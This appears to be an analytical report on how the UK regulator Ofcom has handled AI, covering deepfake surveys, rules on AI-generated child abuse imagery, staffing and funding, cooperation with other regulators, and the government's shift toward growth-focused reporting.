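In June 2024, Ofcom polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over and 1,000 children aged 8 to 15. Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024) reports that 43% of the older group and 50% of the children thought they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months. Among adults who had seen one, 14% said they had seen a sexual deepfake. In the 2025/26 edition of its Strategic Approach, Ofcom misprints this figure as "1 in 5" and omits that it applies only to people who had seen a deepfake. The most common kind among children was funny or satirical, so seeing a deepfake does not necessarily mean being harmed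 by it.

These figures also depend on people recognising deepfakes, and only 9% of the older group were confident that they could identify one. Some people will have missed convincing fakes, and others may have mistaken real footage for a fake.

Ofcom's later figures don't show whether the situation is improving, because it asked about different things each time. Its research for 2025 found that 22% of internet users had encountered fake or deceptive images or videos, about half the figure for deepfakes in 2024. In another survey, 34% of adults felt confident about recognising AI-generated content. Ofcom would need to ask the same questions every year to find out whether exposure is falling.

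Evidence on the most serious harms suggests the opposite. Ofcom's 2025/26 edition cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, that reports of AI-generated abuse material quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. It also cites a study by the online safety organisation Internet Matters, in which 10% of children aged 13 to 16 had been the subject of a fake nude image or video or knew someone who had. These findings show how much harm Ofcom's measures would have to reduce, but they don't show that the measures failed, because both predate the new duties and reports can rise when people look harder.

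Ofcom evidently thought its first codes were not enough, and on 16 November 2026 it announced stronger rules on child sexual abuse material. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* attributes the change to the growing amount of this material, which AI has made easier to produce. The rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

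Large platforms will also have to look for abuse material that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). This should help detect newly generated images, which hash matching misses. All platforms that host user-shared content will have to permanently ban adults they discover sharing the material or grooming children, with exceptions for victims and some others.

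The requirement to detect new material covers only content users share publicly. In encrypted chats, platforms can judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms, and Ofcom acknowledges that this may seriously interfere with privacy. It also says it has no power to make companies scan people's devices. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027, nearly three years after Ofcom listed AI-generated child abuse imagery among its main concerns.

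## Staff, money and yearly reporting to government

Donelan's letter suggested that regulators state how many people they had working on AI, what they spent on it and what they lacked. Ofcom gave only the staff numbers. It reported over 100 technology experts in its data and technology teams, about 60 of them in AI. Some had built AI tools, including one that estimates people's ages and another that puts invisible watermarks on images.

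### Sixty AI experts

The number is hard to interpret because Ofcom did not define an AI expert. Dawes had given MPs a similar figure in October 2023, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). She said about 50 of Ofcom's roughly 1,350 staff worked in data science and machine learning, and that Ofcom had other specialists in areas such as computer vision. She thought this was enough "for now".

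Ofcom published the same figures again in June 2025, and Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, repeated them to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Breeze estimated that Ofcom regulated around 150,000 online services. The number of AI experts apparently stayed at about 60 for nearly two years, while the main online safety duties came into force, though Ofcom may not have counted again. The 2026/27 edition gives no staff figures, but describes Ofcom's in-house laboratory for testing safety technology and the interesting work Ofcom can offer recruits.

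Breeze told the committee that the speed of change was the biggest challenge and that Ofcom had the resources to meet it. That may be true, but Ofcom has never published a comparison of its capability and its needs, so nobody outside can check. It is also hard to tell from a headcount whether the experts are looking at the right products. Ofcom's chair admitted, for example, that the regulator had not known what Grok did until it began investigating.

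Ofcom still looks well staffed beside some other regulators. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency reported the equivalent of about three full-time employees working on AI as a medical device, and expected to have 7.5 within a year, according to techUK, a trade association for technology companies. The figures aren't directly comparable because the medicines regulator counted staff time on one type of product, while Ofcom counted experts across its whole remit. Unlike Ofcom, the medicines regulator published a forecast of its team's growth.

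techUK judged that the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of Ofcom and the competition, data protection and financial conduct regulators, had produced the most comprehensive plans. It thought they had the resources and expertise to carry them out, and contrasted them with the medicines and equality regulators, which it said desperately needed more. This is useful as a comparison between regulators. It is weaker evidence that Ofcom had enough people, because being better prepared than a regulator with three people on AI is not a demanding test.

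### The £10 million fund

Ofcom did not publish an AI budget, and it may not have had a single one to report. Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI work ran across the whole organisation and that the strategy team coordinated it. Ofcom could still have estimated the cost of the staff it had already counted.

Ofcom is funded mainly by fees from the companies it regulates, but the government caps its total spending. Dawes said that the Treasury had held the cap flat in cash terms for many years, which would eventually create "real constraints". She said Ofcom's resources were broadly adequate for its existing remit, but it would need more if the government asked it to do more on AI. Five months later, Ofcom published a plan with 21 pieces of AI work and did not say whether the work needed extra money.

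In *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* (6 February 2024), the UK government announced £10 million for research and practical tools to prepare regulators for the risks and opportunities of AI and improve their skills. techUK thought the money would help with individual projects but pointed out that it did not raise regulators' overall funding.

*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a May 2024 report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the fund "clearly insufficient". The committee calculated that splitting the money equally between 14 regulators would give each one about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover.

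Microsoft's turnover is a poor guide to what a regulator needs. An equal share of the money for each regulator would be about £714,000. At a rough guess of £80,000 a year to employ a specialist, that would pay for about nine people for one year. This would have made a large difference to the medicines regulator's team and a modest one to Ofcom's. Ofcom does not say in any of its three strategy documents whether it received any of the money.

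The committee was particularly concerned about Ofcom, which had to introduce the online safety regime while responding to AI in its other sectors. The committee asked the next government for funding that matched the task, and suggested considering a levy on industry.

The government replied in January 2025, after a change of governing party. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, it said it was committed to ensuring that regulators had "the right expertise and resources" and would fund improvements to their AI capabilities. Whittaker's summary mentions neither an amount nor a levy. The following month, a House of Lords committee also called on the government to resource the digital regulators fully (MLex, 2025).

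The government had also promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its next spending review. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that her organisation had never had that discussion. Its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, with a small rise due in the coming year. Ofcom was in a much better position, but it depended partly on regulators like hers. For example, bias in an automated moderation system could concern both regulators, and they had worked together on fairness in AI through the DRCF.

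### Cooperation with other regulators and DSIT

The government's approach depended on regulators cooperating, because a single AI product can fall under several of them. A company developing an app that estimates children's ages from their faces might need to ask Ofcom whether the method is good enough for online safety law, and ask the data protection regulator whether it can lawfully use the images.

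The DRCF designed its AI and Digital Hub so that a company could send one question to a single contact point and get free, informal advice from the relevant regulators. The DRCF would also publish case studies so that other firms could learn from the answers. It wanted to give companies more confidence and get products to market sooner.

The AI and Digital Hub ran as a pilot during 2024/25. In June 2025 Ofcom said that the DRCF would evaluate it and develop a successor, but did not say how many companies had used it. A year later Ofcom still gave no number of users, reported no evaluation results and no longer mentioned the hub by name. It described a "thematic hub" where regulators, companies and researchers discussed agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks without constant human direction. The DRCF published the results in March 2026.

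Such a discussion can help a whole industry, but it doesn't replace an answer to one company's question. Ofcom and the other DRCF members were still considering new forms of support, possibly including generative AI tools. Ofcom had separately spoken to more than 60 entrepreneurs, companies and other industry contacts about the difficulties of innovating in its sectors.

DSIT was to contribute the Central AI Risk Function, a team that would watch for risks across the economy. In its 2024/25 document, Ofcom promised to work closely with the team to identify, measure and monitor AI risks. The government set up the team. By January 2025, however, ministers were describing its job as working with the AI Safety Institute and helping government departments reduce AI risks, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ofcom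 doesn't mention the team in either later edition. It reports working with the institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which is a research body and is not responsible for coordinating regulators.

DSIT had also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers, and Dawes supported the idea. When she appeared before a committee of MPs in 2023, its chair, Greg Clark, asked why Ofcom did not tell the government which powers it lacked. Dawes answered that Ofcom does recommend changes to the law, and gave public service broadcasting as an example. She said, when discussing deepfakes, that Parliament should decide whether to regulate disinformation more widely.

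In its 2024 report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to publish the review as soon as practicable and to legislate quickly if it found gaps. According to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the government replied that it was confident in the existing regulators and pointed to a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which would help them update rules, speed up approvals and work together. These tasks are useful, but none involves identifying AI services that no regulator covers.

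The review seems to have lapsed. In 2025/26 Ofcom said it would continue to look for gaps in its own powers and coordinate with the government. That December the AI minister was still inviting lawmakers to point out gaps, which suggests that no finished review was available. The 2026/27 edition omits the promise. By then the Grok reports had exposed a large gap, and Ofcom was helping the government prepare regulations to fill it.

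### From five principles to growth

The government also changed what it wanted regulators to report. In January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 measures for making the UK a leading AI country. In the plan, it asked regulators to explain how they were supporting innovation and growth. Ofcom responded in its next two editions.

| | 2024/25 edition | 2025/26 edition | 2026/27 edition |
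|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 March 2024 | 6 June 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
| What the government wanted to know | How Ofcom applies the five principles | How Ofcom regulates AI and supports innovation | How Ofcom supports growth |
| First subject after the introduction | Legal powers | Opportunities from AI | Ofcom's own regulatory principles |
| White paper and its five principles | Both cited | Neither named | Neither named |
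| AI experts | About 60 | About 60 | No figure |

In the 2025/26 edition, Ofcom says it is focusing mainly on opportunities and gives only a high-level summary of the risks. It describes how AI could plan postal delivery routes, caption live television and find faults in phone networks. It also offers its own data, such as measurements of mobile signal strength, for training AI models.

The 2026/27 edition is again organised around principles, this time the ones Ofcom uses for all its regulation. Ofcom has a "bias against intervention" but will act promptly when it needs to, chooses the least intrusive method that will work, and consults before imposing rules. These principles govern Ofcom's own behaviour, whereas DSIT's five were about how companies should build and use AI. For example, transparency here means that Ofcom is open about its own decisions, not that a platform should tell users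 when they are dealing with AI.

Some ideas from DSIT's five principles still appear, but without the label. In an annex on agentic AI, Ofcom warns that people may find it difficult to understand or contest decisions these systems make, which is very close to two of the principles. However, Ofcom no longer explains how its work relates to each of the five, so a reader can't see whether its weak answers on fairness and redress have improved.

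The government's case for the change was mostly economic. In the UK government's official response to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the Prime Minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said it was already preventing illness in the health service. A regulator can delay those benefits if companies don't understand its rules, and Ofcom's industry contacts told it that regulatory uncertainty was holding back adoption. Ofcom also has a legal duty to consider investment, innovation and growth, so the request was within its remit. Ministers planned a separate law for the few companies developing the most powerful models, which would leave existing regulators to deal with how people use AI.

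Critics thought the government was asking regulators to help with growth while neglecting what they needed to control the risks. In evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025, a witness complained that ministers had announced no plans to address "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing". The witness also expected the promised law to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT.

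One of the better arguments for the critics comes from Ofcom itself, which reported in 2025 that companies would be the first to benefit from AI, while the risks would fall mainly on consumers. If so, a yearly report about adoption will tend to reflect the interests of the companies, which can also afford to explain their problems to Ofcom. William Malcolm of the data protection regulator told the committee that growth and protection need not be in tension. Clear rules can serve both, but they seem harder to reconcile when a platform wants to launch a chatbot before it has finished testing it for harm.

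There is little sign that the new emphasis made Ofcom more lenient. It completed its first online safety codes and opened the Grok investigation after the government changed its request. The reporting has more clearly suffered, since Ofcom's later editions are almost useless for deciding whether regulators need a legal duty to consider the five principles.

Dawes had doubted that such a duty would achieve much. She told MPs in 2023 that putting the principles into law would not solve the problem of deepfakes, because Ofcom would still need Parliament to change the law for the sector concerned. Parliament's response to the Grok reports in 2026 supported her view. It created a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services but left the principles voluntary.

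In June 2026 Ofcom was preparing to take on responsibilities for data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before Parliament. The government chose the same bill for its October clause on inspecting AI companies. The proposed law on the most powerful AI models made less progress. In January 2025 ministers promised to consult on it shortly. Ofcom's 2025/26 plan included taking part in the consultation, but its 2026/27 plan does not mention it.
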